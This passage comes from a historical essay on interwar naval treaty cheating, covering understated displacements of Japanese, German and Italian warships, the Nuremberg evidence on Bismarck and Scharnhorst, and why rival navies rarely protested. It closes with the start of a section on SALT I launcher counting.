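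Shipbuilders at that time calculated a hull's strength for waves twenty times as long as they were high, but the waves in the typhoon were only about ten times as long. In such waves the stress on a destroyer of this type rose by 45 per cent in the middle and 69 per cent towards the bow, where the designers had used thinner structure to save weight. The destroyers were also considerably heavier than planned. An officer had found wrinkles in the plating of one of them that July and wanted the Navy to reconsider using the type in the manoeuvres, but his superior refused for fear of embarrassment.

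Kobayashi partly blames the naval treaties, which he says led Japan to sacrifice strength for guns. That explanation is fair for *Chidori* but fits the two destroyers badly. They belonged to a type that had been in service for seven years, and no treaty limited Japan's total destroyer tonnage when the Navy designed it. The Navy wanted as many weapons as possible on each ship, even when the rules allowed larger ones. The treaties encouraged this by limiting Japan to a smaller battle fleet, but they didn't determine the weight of these hulls.

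Japan also failed to get sound ships by declaring false weights. *Mogami* was nearly a third heavier than declared, yet its hull cracked during gunnery trials because the designers had used much of the extra weight for more weapons and equipment and too little for the structure supporting them.

### Repairs and the final weights

Repairs made the ships heavier again. The Navy went back to rivets for the most stressed parts of the hull, and it widened *Suzuya* and *Kumano* with new bulges while they were still in the yard. They entered service at 11,200 tons and two knots slower than planned. *Ryujo* got larger bulges and 1,200 tons of ballast. The Navy finished strengthening the fleet at the end of 1938. *Mogami* and her sister *Mikuma* later displaced about 12,400 tons with their new guns and bulges.

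The table compares official weights with reported ones. Trial weights include fuel, which official weights exclude, so the difference between them is not all due to cheating.

| Ship | Official standard displacement (tons) | Reported weight | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nachi* | 10,000 | 13,338 metric tons | Trial | Weapons and Warfare |
| *Nachi* | 10,000 | about 11,250 tons | Standard, estimated from the trial | Weapons and Warfare |
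| *Myoko* class | 10,000 | 11,633 tons | Standard | *Myōkō-class cruiser* |
| *Mogami* | 8,500 | 11,169 tons | On trials, probably close to standard | Military Wiki |
| *Suzuya* and *Kumano* | 8,500 | 11,200 tons | Standard, with bulges | Military Wiki |
| *Ryujo* | 8,000 | about 10,000 tons | Unspecified, before ballast | Navypedia |
| *Tomozuru* | 527 | 737 metric tons | Trial | Kojima |

*Tomozuru* is the only ship here that may have been legal. The treaty did not require Japan to report the weight of an exempt boat, but the figure of 527 tons was public. The Evening Post's *All Hands Lost* (1934), a New Zealand news report from the day after the accident, called her "a 527 tonner". The 30 extra tons that the shipyard found in *Chidori* would bring a boat of this class to 557 tons, which leaves 43 tons for the bulges under the 600-ton limit. Judging by her trial weight, *Tomozuru* was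 within that limit (610 metric tons) only if the fuel and reserve boiler water she carried on trial came to at least 127 metric tons.

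## Germany's false tonnage figures, 1928–1939

Germany signed neither the Washington treaty nor the London one, but the Treaty of Versailles had already limited its navy much more tightly in 1919. According to the State Department's *Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, Germany could keep six old battleships in commission and replace each one after twenty years with an "armoured ship" of no more than 10,000 tons. Article 190 set that figure but did not limit the calibre of the guns. It also didn't specify whether the 10,000 tons included fuel, since the naval powers did not agree on a standard ton until 1922.

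### The armoured ships

The German Navy began to discuss replacements in 1927. According to *Historical Background*, a history on a website about the battleship *Bismarck*, it chose a faster ship with thinner armour over a slow, well-protected one. It laid down *Deutschland*, the first of three, in February 1929 (the State Department's notes give June 1928). The class had six 28 cm (11-inch) guns and a speed of 26 knots. Its diesel engines burned less fuel than steam engines, which gave it a long range, and the shipyards welded the hull to save weight.

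The Washington powers could not easily build a ship like *Deutschland*, because guns of that size would have made it a capital ship under their treaty. *Deutschland* therefore outgunned every foreign 10,000-ton cruiser, and most battleships that could sink it were too slow to catch it. France responded by starting two 26,500-ton battlecruisers with 33 cm guns.

*Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* records a German admission that the three ships exceeded the treaty limit. In May 1946 Walter Siemers, the lawyer for Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German Navy from 1928, told the court that a defence affidavit had put the three ships at 30,000 tons together, and that Raeder had noticed the mistake. The correct figure was about 34,000 tons, an average of 11,300 tons each, which is 13 per cent over the limit in Article 190. The 34,000 tons presumably exclude fuel, so the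 excess would be larger under a stricter reading of Versailles that counted it.

Hitler approved a fourth armoured ship in December 1933 and a fifth soon afterwards. Raeder testified that Hitler at first allowed 18,000 to 19,000 tons for each, and that the Navy knew a third gun turret would bring each to about 26,000. Either weight broke Article 190. The Nuremberg judgment, on the French history site PHDN, records that in June 1934 Hitler told Raeder to keep the construction of ships over 10,000 tons secret. Raeder agreed under questioning by Siemers that any foreign expert who sighted such a ship would notice that 10,000 tons had become 26,000, so the secret could not have lasted long. The Navy then redesigned both ships, which became *Gneisenau* and *Scharnhorst*, and laid new keels in May and June 1935.

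### The agreements of 1935 and 1937

On 18 June 1935 Britain and Germany agreed between themselves to replace the Versailles limits with a ratio. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) caps the German fleet at 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Germany agreed in principle to apply the ratio to each category of ship separately. For submarines the ratio could rise to 45 per cent, and higher after notice and discussion. Britain was allowed 525,000 tons of capital ships, so Germany was allowed 183,750.

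The notes did not require either government to report the weight of a particular ship, but a second agreement did. The two governments signed it on 17 July 1937, and it took effect on 4 November. Its text, in the League of Nations' *Treaty Series* (1938), limits a capital ship to 35,000 tons, and Article 8 rates every vessel at its standard displacement. Under Article 12, each government had to give the other a ship's displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draught at least four months before laying the keel, and again within a month of completing the ship. Every January it had to report important alterations from the previous year. Article 20 required the same particulars for ships already under construction, within a month of the agreement taking effect. In a dispatch of December 1937 in Papers Past, the British naval journalist Hector Bywater called this exchange of information the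 most important provision apart from the limits on size and armament.

German declarations broke different obligations depending on the ship and the year. On 13 November 1935 the German naval attaché in London reported *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* at 26,000 tons, with a draught of 7.5 metres. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), which summarises his report from the German archives, shows that he also dated their keels to February 1934, although the Navy had abandoned those keels. The ships really weighed about 31,300 tons. The Navy broke Article 190 by laying their new keels shortly before 18 June 1935. After that date the ships broke no size limit that bound Germany towards Britain, since 31,300 tons was under 35,000, and the 1935 notes did not require the attaché's report. The understatement did distort the count under the 35 per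 cent ratio. From December 1937 Germany was also in breach of Article 20, whether it repeated the old figures or sent none.

Germany declared *Bismarck* and her sister *Tirpitz* at 35,000 tons, the most that the 1937 agreement allowed, but designed them at 41,700 tons. It had laid them down in 1936, before the agreement took effect. Article 2 forbade the construction of oversized ships after that date, but Article 10 let oversized ships already laid down keep their existing category. Germany could therefore have argued that the agreement tolerated a 41,700-ton *Bismarck*, provided that it reported that tonnage. The breach of Articles 8 and 20 is much harder to defend. At Nuremberg Siemers conceded "an evident infringement of the treaty", and Raeder did not dispute it.

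The agreement limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Germany declared its *Hipper* class of heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons, but naval reference books usually put the finished ships at around 14,000. The agreement classed any surface warship above 10,000 tons as a capital ship, and Article 4 banned new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons until 1943. This ruled out new 14,000-ton cruisers but not ships already under construction, such as the *Hipper* class, so here too the clearest breach was the false report.

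The declared weight also affected how many cruisers Germany could build. The London treaty had allowed Britain 146,800 tons of heavy cruisers, so Germany's 35 per cent share was 51,380 tons if the ratio applied to heavy cruisers separately, as Germany had accepted in principle. That was enough for the five *Hipper*-class ships Germany laid down if each weighed 10,000 tons, but for only three at 14,000. Japan got a sixth cruiser out of its allowance in much the same way, with *Mogami*.

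### Document C-23

The evidence for the battleships is much better, because the German Navy recorded the true and false figures side by side. A Navy High Command memorandum of 18 February 1938 lists "actual" and "notified" weights and draughts. American prosecutors put it before the Nuremberg court in November 1945 as part of document C-23, and an English translation appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). The last two columns below give the block coefficient, which is not in the document and was calculated with the displacement formula given earlier.

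| Design (length × beam, metres) | Actual tons | Notified tons | Actual draught (m) | Notified draught (m) | Block coefficient, actual | Block coefficient, notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst* (226 × 30) | 31,300 | 26,000 | 8.55 | 7.50 | 0.535 | 0.507 |
| "F", later *Bismarck* (241 × 36) | 41,700 | 35,000 | 8.69 | 7.90 | 0.548 | 0.506 |
| "H I" (254 × 41) | 56,200 | 46,850 | 9.60 | 8.40 | 0.557 | 0.531 |
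| "H II" (254 × 41) | 56,200 | 45,000 | 9.60 | 8.15 | 0.557 | 0.526 |
| "H III" (254 × 41) | 56,200 | 43,000 | 9.60 | 7.85 | 0.557 | 0.521 |

In the trial record reproduced by PHDN (1945), the prosecutor reads out the first three rows and mistakenly calls the third "F". All three "H" rows describe the same battleship, which Germany had not begun in February 1938. No government could have notified three different weights for one ship, and all three were far above the 35,000-ton limit then in force. The rows are almost certainly options for a future declaration. The first, 46,850, is about 56,200 divided by 1.2, which matches the 20 per cent understatement of the other ships. The third would have hidden 13,200 tons, more than the weight of a *Deutschland*.

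The section that wrote the memorandum also thought it would "under no circumstances be right" to notify more tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan would probably publish soon, because Germany might then be blamed for an arms race.

### What a naval architect could have inferred

Germany declared the length and beam of these ships truthfully and hid the extra weight in the draught. For "F" the notified and actual figures give

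$$C_B=\frac{35{,}560}{241\times36\times7.90\times1.025}=0.506 \qquad C_B=\frac{42{,}370}{241\times36\times8.69\times1.025}=0.548$$

where the top number in each fraction is the weight in metric tons. A British naval architect had only the first set of figures. He would have found a hull that filled 51 per cent of its box, against about 55 per cent for the British battleship *Nelson*.

That was not enough to accuse anyone. *Nelson* was a slow ship, and fast ships need finer hulls, which fill less of the box. The hulls in the German Navy's 1935 studies for *Bismarck*, whose dimensions *Historical Background* lists, fill 0.49 to 0.50 of it. London did not have those studies, but they show that a designer of fast battleships could honestly arrive at a figure as low as the declared one.

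If the architect had been suspicious and assumed that both German hulls were as full as *Nelson*'s, the notified dimensions would have given him about 38,000 tons for *Bismarck* and 28,200 for *Scharnhorst*. He would have found less than half of the true excess in each case, because his calculation still used the false draught.

He could also have seen from the two ships' plans that *Bismarck*'s length times her beam was a quarter more than *Nelson*'s, for the same declared weight. A bigger hull needs more steel, which leaves less weight for armour and guns, so he had grounds to ask what the Germans had given up. But the declared shape had an innocent explanation. Raeder testified that the Navy made the ships broad to reduce their draught, since German river mouths were too shallow for deep ships at some states of the tide.

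As with *Nelson*, the unknown weight of fuel on board would have confused anyone who read the finished ship's draught marks. *Bismarck Weights*, a weight breakdown of the completed ship, lists 7,782 metric tons of fuel, lubricating oil and boiler water. A true 35,000-ton ship carrying all of that would have weighed about 1,000 metric tons more than the real design carrying none of it. The same breakdown puts the finished *Bismarck* at 43,978 metric tons standard, or about 43,300 treaty tons, so her excess over 35,000 tons had grown from 19 per cent in the design to 24 per cent by the time she entered service.

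### Raeder's explanation

Raeder admitted the breach but insisted that stronger armament had nothing to do with it. He said that because Germany would have few battleships, the Navy wanted them to be as hard to sink as possible and divided the hulls into more compartments. The new bulkheads added weight and made the ships float deeper. He added that the designers had not built a heavy warship for many years and that the High Command kept sending supplementary orders to the shipyards. By his account, Germany had reported the original design weight rather than the weight that "gradually resulted".

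This account fits *Scharnhorst* fairly well. Raeder testified that in 1934 the Navy expected her to displace 25,000 to 26,000 tons, close to the 26,000 tons it reported in 1935. The draughts also fit. When a hull of fixed shape gets heavier, how far it sinks depends on its area at the waterline. *Scharnhorst*'s extra 5,300 tons and extra 1.05 metres of draught imply a waterline area that fills 74 per cent of a rectangle of her length and beam, and the "H" rows imply 72 to 74 per cent. So the reported figure may have been an honest estimate that the Navy failed to correct.

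*Bismarck* is different, because an extra 6,700 tons on only 0.79 metres of extra draught would need a waterline area filling 97 per cent of the rectangle formed by the ship's length and beam. No ship with a pointed bow comes near that. Bulkheads inside a hull do not change its outer shape, so adding them cannot explain the difference between the notified ship and the actual one. Perhaps the designers redrew the hull after choosing the figures, or somebody picked a draught that looked plausible or made a clerical error.

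The design history is also evidence against Raeder. According to *Historical Background*, the Navy planned a 35,000-ton ship with 33 cm guns in 1934 and soon found that she would be too heavy unless it thinned the armour. In 1935 it seriously considered 38 cm guns, even if they increased displacement, and the studies that followed ran from 39,000 to 43,000 tons. The Navy placed the contract that November, so it probably knew before construction began that the ship would be overweight, and the bigger guns were part of the reason. This evidence is weakened because the history does not state how much fuel the study weights include. If they include a partial load, the lightest study could have been close to 35,000 tons standard, though the heaviest could hardly have been.

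The "H" rows are even harder to reconcile with his account. Construction had not begun, so changes made while building the ship could not explain a false figure, and the Navy had already worked out a matching false draught for each candidate weight.

One of Siemers's three further points for the defence was that Germany's total stayed within the 35 per cent ratio. The true weights in C-23 support this. *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau*, *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* add up to 146,000 tons, and the armoured ships' 34,000 bring the total to 180,000, out of 183,750 allowed. On the declared figures, Germany appeared to have 31,750 tons to spare, but it had only 3,750. Unlike Japan with its cruisers, Germany had not yet used the hidden tonnage to build more battleships than its allowance covered.

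The judgment quotes two German historians who thought Germany had kept the agreement least of all on submarines. Raeder called this "perfectly wrong" in the transcript kept by the Nuremberg Trials Project (1946), and said that in 1938 Germany still had fewer submarines than the 45 per cent it was allowed.

Siemers also overstated the 1937 agreement when he argued that it let a government depart from its terms when its security required it. Article 26, the general clause on security, permits departures only from the yearly building programme, and Article 25 permits larger ships only if an outside power builds them first. Both require notice to the other government, as Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, the British prosecutor, pointed out in court.

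The third point was that the size limit soon changed. On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised it to 45,000 tons, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that day (Hansard, 1938), and Britain and Germany signed a matching protocol. Siemers said that this settled the difference. The new limit made a ship of 41,700 tons lawful, but Germany still had to report her weight. The change also removed the best reason for concealment. Germany could then have corrected *Bismarck*'s figure without admitting to a ship over the current limit, although it would have had to admit that its earlier figure was false.

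Maxwell-Fyfe asked Raeder why he had not simply told Britain that the ships had come out 20 per cent heavier for defensive reasons. "I cannot tell you that today," Raeder replied. Maxwell-Fyfe then cited the passage in C-23 about the arms race. Raeder said that it concerned a future date. He was probably right, since the passage fits the "H" designs better than the ships already under construction. But he added that the Navy had not wanted to give the impression of increasing its ships' offensive power. That is a political reason for giving a false figure, and it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the weights had merely drifted upward.

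Whether the purpose was defensive mattered to the court because it was trying Raeder for planning aggressive war. It made no difference to the tonnage count, since a ton of bulkheads counted the same as a ton of guns. The dispute was partly about Raeder's own note of his talk with Hitler in June 1934, in which he wrote of developing the fleet *gegen England*. The prosecution translated this as "against England". Raeder claimed that it meant keeping pace with British designs, and pointed out that Germany was then seeking an agreement with Britain. His account of matching foreign gun calibres is credible in itself, but it strains the ordinary meaning of *gegen*.

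On 28 April 1939 Germany renounced the 35 per cent ratio and the exchange of information. In a memorandum, the German Government blamed Britain's policy of "encirclement" and argued that the duty to exchange information depended on "open confidence" between the two countries. The Navy had drawn up its table of actual and notified weights fourteen months earlier.

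## What other navies knew and did about the false figures

No foreign government had anything like the German Navy's table of actual and notified weights. Naval staffs abroad worked from the declared figures, photographs, attachés' reports, and what their own ship designers thought possible. This evidence often made them suspicious, but they could hardly ever prove anything with it.

### *Mogami* on paper

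Foreign designers had good reason to doubt the declared figures for *Mogami*. The American *Brooklyn* class, designed under the same treaty, also had fifteen guns of about six inches, but it displaced nearly 10,000 tons and was more than four knots slower. Japan claimed to have fitted similar guns and much more powerful engines into 8,500 tons. Its shipyards did weld the hulls to save weight, so other navies couldn't rule out that the Japanese were simply better at building light ships.

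By 1942 the US Navy no longer believed the declared weight. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet from October, gives 8,500 tons as the official displacement and 14,000 as the estimated one. That is weak evidence of what anyone suspected in 1935, because *Mogami* had since been given a stronger hull, bulges and 8-inch guns, which raised her displacement from a little over 11,000 tons to about 12,400. The American estimate was therefore about 1,600 tons too high if it meant standard displacement, and roughly right if it included most of her fuel.

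The dimensions on the sheet don't fit the estimate of 14,000 tons. The sheet gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a mean draught of 14 feet 9 inches, and a box of that size holds about 15,900 tons of seawater. A ship of 8,500 tons would fill 54 per cent of the box, which is normal for a cruiser. A ship of 14,000 tons would fill 88 per cent, which is closer to the shape of a barge. The analysts had apparently rejected Japan's displacement figure but kept a draught that matched it. Their estimate must have come from something else, perhaps the guns and armour, or the photographs that American aircraft took of her sister *Mikuma* sinking in June 1942.

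American analysts did not question every declared figure. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Bolzano* (1943) lists an Italian heavy cruiser at the treaty weight of 10,000 tons and adds no estimate, although the British had reason from 1936 on to doubt the declared weights of Italian cruisers.

### *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was one of four *Zara*-class ships with an "official" treaty weight of 10,000 tons (Eger 2021, *Warship Wednesday, July 21, 2021*). The ships really displaced between 11,300 and 11,700 tons, and *Gorizia* was the heaviest. In August 1936 she was on her way home from Germany and had just left Tangier when a tank of aviation fuel exploded, and she put into Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined her in dry dock there and concluded that she was over the limit.

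It is unclear exactly what the Gibraltar dockyard measured, but a ship's true weight is much easier to estimate in dry dock than at sea. *Gorizia*'s extra 1,700 tons made her float about 65 centimetres deeper than a ship with the same hull that weighed what was declared. Fuel and other consumables could add another 2,600 tons, or about a metre, so an observer at sea could not have told the two apart. The dockyard could read her draught marks as she came in, ask or estimate what was in her tanks, and measure the underwater shape of her hull. The hull measurements would have given it the block coefficient, which no government had to declare. It could probably have worked out her weight to within a few hundred tons.

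Britain made no formal complaint, though it had a strong legal case. Under the Washington treaty, which Italy had signed, the four overweight cruisers were capital ships and should have counted towards Italy's capital-ship total. But the treaty had only four months left to run, and Italy had not yet joined its successor. Britain would also have had to explain why it had measured a ship that came in for emergency repairs.

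Italy gained less from understating its cruisers' weight than Japan or Germany did. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) notes that France and Italy had refused to sign the part of the 1930 treaty that set totals for cruisers. The extra tons made each Italian cruiser stronger, but Italy had no cruiser total to stay under, so understating the weight didn't allow it to build more ships.

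In October 1934 the newspaper report *Sea Terror* announced that Italy's battleships *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* would each displace 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, and carry 16-inch guns. The ships got 15-inch guns, and naval reference books put their standard displacement at more than 40,000 tons.

### British suspicions of *Bismarck*

Joseph Maiolo's 1996 article on the Admiralty's technical intelligence from 1936 to 1939 is titled "I Believe the Hun is Cheating", according to the bibliography of the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies. The title is in quotation marks, so presumably somebody in or near the Admiralty expressed that belief before the war. The British nevertheless largely accepted Germany's figure of 35,000 tons for the Bismarck until after they had sunk the ship.

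The German figures were consistent with each other, so arithmetic alone could not expose them. A ship that looked too powerful for its declared weight could also be taken as evidence of German skill rather than of a false declaration. *Germany's Fleet*, a news report of July 1936, repeated the official 26,000 tons for the two battleships then being built, *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, and added that people considered them equal to much heavier ships because of what the Germans had learnt.

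The false draught that Germany declared may have misled the Admiralty about German strategy as well as tonnage. An unsigned article on Weapons and Warfare claims that the British refused to believe Germany meant *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* for the open ocean. This is weak evidence, but it fits the declared dimensions, because a broad hull with a shallow draught suits the Baltic and the German river mouths.

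Maiolo's 1998 book presents the Admiralty as acting more deliberately. The publisher's summary, on Buchhandlung Schwartz's *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* page, describes the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Hitler as far more rational than earlier studies had suggested. Rasor, in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, summarises the book as arguing that Hitler ignored his naval staff's advice and so "played into hands of British". The most likely reason is that Britain knew how to fight a small fleet of conventional battleships, and had more to fear from submarines and fast raiders that attacked merchant ships. If the Admiralty saw it that way, it could accept a few thousand extra tons in each German battleship, because it had much more to lose from a quarrel that ended the agreement.

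Public doubts came only after the battle. On 31 May the Daily Express (1941) reported that a British officer who had watched *Bismarck* sink thought she "might be nearer 50,000 tons" than 35,000. His estimate was close to her full-load weight, which NavWeaps gives as 49,136 tons. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Cruise of the Bismarck* also puts her loaded weight not far short of 50,000. But he was comparing a loaded ship with a figure that left out fuel, so the understatement was only about half of the 15,000 tons he implied.

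### Why suspicion brought no protest

Matthew Wright, on the naval history site Navy General Board (unconnected with the American panel of officers), argues that the duty to declare tonnage was a "double-edged sword", because disputing a government's formal figure meant accusing it of breaking international law. That would have damaged relations well beyond naval matters, so other governments needed solid evidence before they objected, and they had none. Gibraltar seems to be the exception, because the British had a suspect ship in their own dock there.

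The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study points out that, under the traditional arrangement the naval powers relied on, a violation released the other parties as soon as they detected it. A government could therefore either keep quiet or treat the limits as void. Article XXI of the Washington treaty let a power call a conference if a change of circumstances affected its security, but a government that called one over an overweight cruiser would first have had to make the accusation. The treaties gave it no right to ask for a ship to be reweighed and set up no standing body where naval experts could raise doubts in private.

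Keeping quiet also had benefits. The same study found that the Admiralty itself had pressed for the 1935 agreement with Germany, whereas civilians proposed nearly all the other arms agreements of the period. The Admiralty wanted firm information about German building and to prevent a race in numbers. It could learn how many ships were coming, and their length and breadth, even from a false German notification. An open accusation about the weight of one or two ships would have put these benefits at risk.

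Governments also had some reason to doubt their own suspicions. American officers believed through the late 1920s and the 1930s that Japan was fortifying the Pacific islands it held under a League of Nations mandate, where no naval observer could go. The study reports that Japanese records did not support this belief. French intelligence consistently overestimated German violations of the Versailles treaty, which made France less willing to revise the treaty.

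### The treaty of 1936 and the escalator clause

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaties, and its delegates walked out of the next London conference when Britain and the United States refused it equal tonnage. The Second London Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in March 1936, dropped national totals and limited only individual ships. Battleships could still displace up to 35,000 tons but could carry guns of no more than 14 inches. Cruisers could not exceed 8,000 tons or carry guns above 6.1 inches. The treaty also banned capital ships of less than 17,500 tons, which *Naval Gazing* explains as a way to stop anyone from building a large cruiser and calling it a battleship. Together with the cruiser limit, this ban ruled out new surface warships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, except carriers, so a navy could no longer gain much by making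 a design slightly heavier to put it in another category.

Once the limits on each nation's total tonnage were gone, a signatory that understated a ship's tonnage could no longer use the difference to build another ship. It could only hide that the ship was stronger than declared. The signatories also had to tell each other their building plans every year, and the details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel.

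The treaty contained two provisions for powers outside it, which people often confuse. Under the first, the limit on gun calibre would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the treaty by 1 April 1937. Under the second, the signatories could consult each other and depart from the size limits if a power outside the treaty built a ship that broke them. Wright stresses that the size limit did not rise automatically, although even some authoritative books state that it did.

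Japan's deadline for accepting the 14-inch gun limit came too late for Britain. Heavy guns take so long to make that the Admiralty had to order those for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, and Japanese diplomats refused to reveal their decision before the deadline. Britain therefore built all five ships of the *King George V* class with 14-inch guns. The United States was on a slightly different schedule, so it was able to switch its *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns.

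The provision on size came into use in 1938. Japanese diplomats had implied that Japan might build ships of 40,000 tons, and the British and Americans expected them to be at least 43,000. In talks that began on 31 March, the Americans wanted a limit of at least 45,000 tons, since the first sketches for their next fast battleship came to just over 49,000. The British preferred about 40,000, partly because their home docks could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide, though their chief designer thought they could accept 43,000. The three governments settled on 45,000 that June. *Yamato*, which Japan had begun building the previous November, displaced more than 60,000 tons.

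The other powers responded within months when Japan refused to give any figure, but did nothing when Germany gave a false one. Rivals were apparently calmer when they had a declared number, even a wrong one, than when they had none.

Britain also tried to hold Europe to a lower limit. When Italy joined the treaty on 2 December 1938, British officials handed its ambassador a note, which the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938) reported. Britain did not intend to build beyond 40,000 tons unless another European country did so, and in that case it would tell Italy at once. Germany had by then been building *Bismarck* to a design of 41,700 tons for more than two years, and Italy's own *Littorio* was also over 40,000. The condition had been met twice before Britain announced it. (Britain's planned reply, the *Lion* class, came out at about 40,550 tons, so it was slightly over as well.)

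Germany renounced its naval agreement with Britain in April 1939. In late August the Admiralty considered whether any part of the treaties could survive a war with Germany and decided that too little was worth saving. Britain formally denounced them in September.

### How much the cheating mattered

Writing in the 1980s, the arms control critic Robin Ranger argued that the Axis powers' cheating left the democracies vulnerable, since they kept the rules and failed to enforce them. Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) is also critical. Michael Krepon (*Naval Treaties*, Arms Control Wonk, 2012) notes that critics of nuclear arms control drew heavily on this history and blamed the naval treaties for American unpreparedness in the Second World War. He disagrees with them, as do Maiolo and the political scientist Emily Goldman, who put more weight on politics than on excess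 tonnage.

The excess tons can be added up, at least roughly, from the weights in the two previous sections and the Italian ones above.

| Navy | Ships | Excess over declared or permitted weight (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Three armoured ships, four battleships, three heavy cruisers | about 40,000 |
| Japan | Eight *Myoko*- and *Mogami*-class cruisers, the carrier *Ryujo* | about 19,000 |
| Italy | Four *Zara*-class cruisers, two battleships | about 17,000 |

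This comes to about 76,000 tons over 25 ships, and somewhat more if one adds classes such as Japan's *Takao*. Krepon, using the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's figures, reports that under the Washington treaty the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. The later cheating by all three Axis navies was about 4 per cent of these reductions combined.

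The comparison makes the treaties look better than they were, because the 1.8 million tons include old ships and unfinished ones that parliaments might never have paid for. But it is also a problem for the critics, because the United States gave up 356,000 tons more than Japan did, about nineteen times the hidden Japanese tonnage in the table. If the treaties weakened the United States against Japan, most of that effect came from the agreed terms. Even those terms constrained the United States only loosely, since its fleet was below its treaty allowance for years. Krepon writes that in 1936 American building plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress and the president for the ships the country didn't build.

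Germany's cheating looks more serious if one counts only modern battleships. Its four ships came to 28 per cent of Britain's capital-ship allowance instead of the declared 23. This was still under the agreed 35 per cent, but the extra weight was in the ships that mattered most. A British ship of the *King George V* class, held to 35,000 tons, might have to fight a *Bismarck* about a fifth heavier than it was supposed to be.

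The critics' best argument is probably that Britain lost time. Germany was outside the 1936 treaty, so proof of *Bismarck*'s real weight would have let Britain seek a higher limit as soon as the treaty took effect in 1937. Britain instead did so a year later, because of Japan. It laid down the *Lion* class only in mid-1939 and never finished it. However, Britain's docks and its shortage of heavy gun mountings would have slowed any larger ship, and a redesign in 1937 could have delayed the five battleships it did complete.

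*Naval Gazing* defends the treaties because they limited how far a navy could cheat. It argues that it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser of 12,000 tons than an open design of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns. The tonnage figures support this fairly well. While Japan was bound by a limit, its worst known excess on a large warship was about 31 per cent. Its first battleship after it left was more than 70 per cent over the old limit. Germany's planned "H" class, at 56,200 tons, suggests that the restraint was weakening even inside an agreement, although Germany laid down none of those ships until it had renounced the limits.

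The treaties redirected competition more than they reduced it. Krepon calls the ten-year holiday in battleship building a fiction because the navies kept competing in heavy cruisers and submarines. An essay in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) nonetheless presents the treaties as an example of mutual benefit, and the money that Britain, Japan and the United States saved on battleships in the 1920s is good evidence for that.

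Japan and Germany both left their naval agreements for reasons other than being caught cheating. Japan walked out publicly when it was refused parity. Germany renounced its agreement during a quarrel with Britain over Poland, while its false figures were still undetected. American newspapers took Japan's departure lightly. According to a later U.S. Naval Institute article, the Washington Post saw "no cause for excitement". The article contrasts this with the historian Stephen Pelz's verdict that the failed conference began the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor.

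## Counting missile launchers in SALT I, 1969–1977

The naval treaties relied on figures each government reported about its own ships. When the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969, they looked for something each side could count for itself and settled on missile launchers.

Sidney Graybeal, a former American compliance official, told a secret hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers in about 1966, because their satellites and other sensors could monitor launchers more easily (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). A silo takes months to dig and stays where it is. Shipyards build missile submarines slowly in a few known places, and the boats have to return to port. A missile, however, can leave its factory under cover, and Lowenthal noted that an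 observer may detect raw materials arriving and work shifts changing without learning what the plant makes.

The Americans most feared warheads accurate enough to destroy their missiles in their silos. Christman, an American army officer who supported SALT II, explains in *The Selling of SALT* (1979) that the United States could monitor a missile's size, weight, number of stages and type of fuel, but not the gyroscopes and on-board computers that make it accurate.

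### What each side could keep

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with a treaty limiting defences against missiles. The agreement's text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), bans both sides from starting to build "additional" fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. It also bans them from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding what the satellites monitor.

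The agreement gives no number for land-based launchers, so the figures in the first row below come from *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study by the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank. The other figures come from a protocol to the agreement.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
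| Launch tubes on submarines, without replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Launch tubes on submarines, with replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

To go beyond 740 submarine tubes, the Soviet Union had to retire one older launcher for each extra tube. If it retired only old land-based launchers, its total stayed at 2,358 however many submarines it built. The American total on the same basis was 1,710, so the agreement allowed the Soviet Union 38 per cent more launchers.

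The United States accepted this partly because it led in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not count. American officials also wanted to stop the rapid growth of the Soviet programme. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. The United States had no plans to build more silos, so it gave up little by agreeing to a freeze.

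The agreement also left out mobile land-based launchers. The American delegation proposed banning them but withdrew the proposal six days before the signing, then declared that the United States would consider such launchers "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile built from the first two stages of an intercontinental one. The State Department judged that the missile could reach western Alaska but not the 48 contiguous states, so it also fell outside the agreement's definition of an ICBM.

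### More warheads in the same silos

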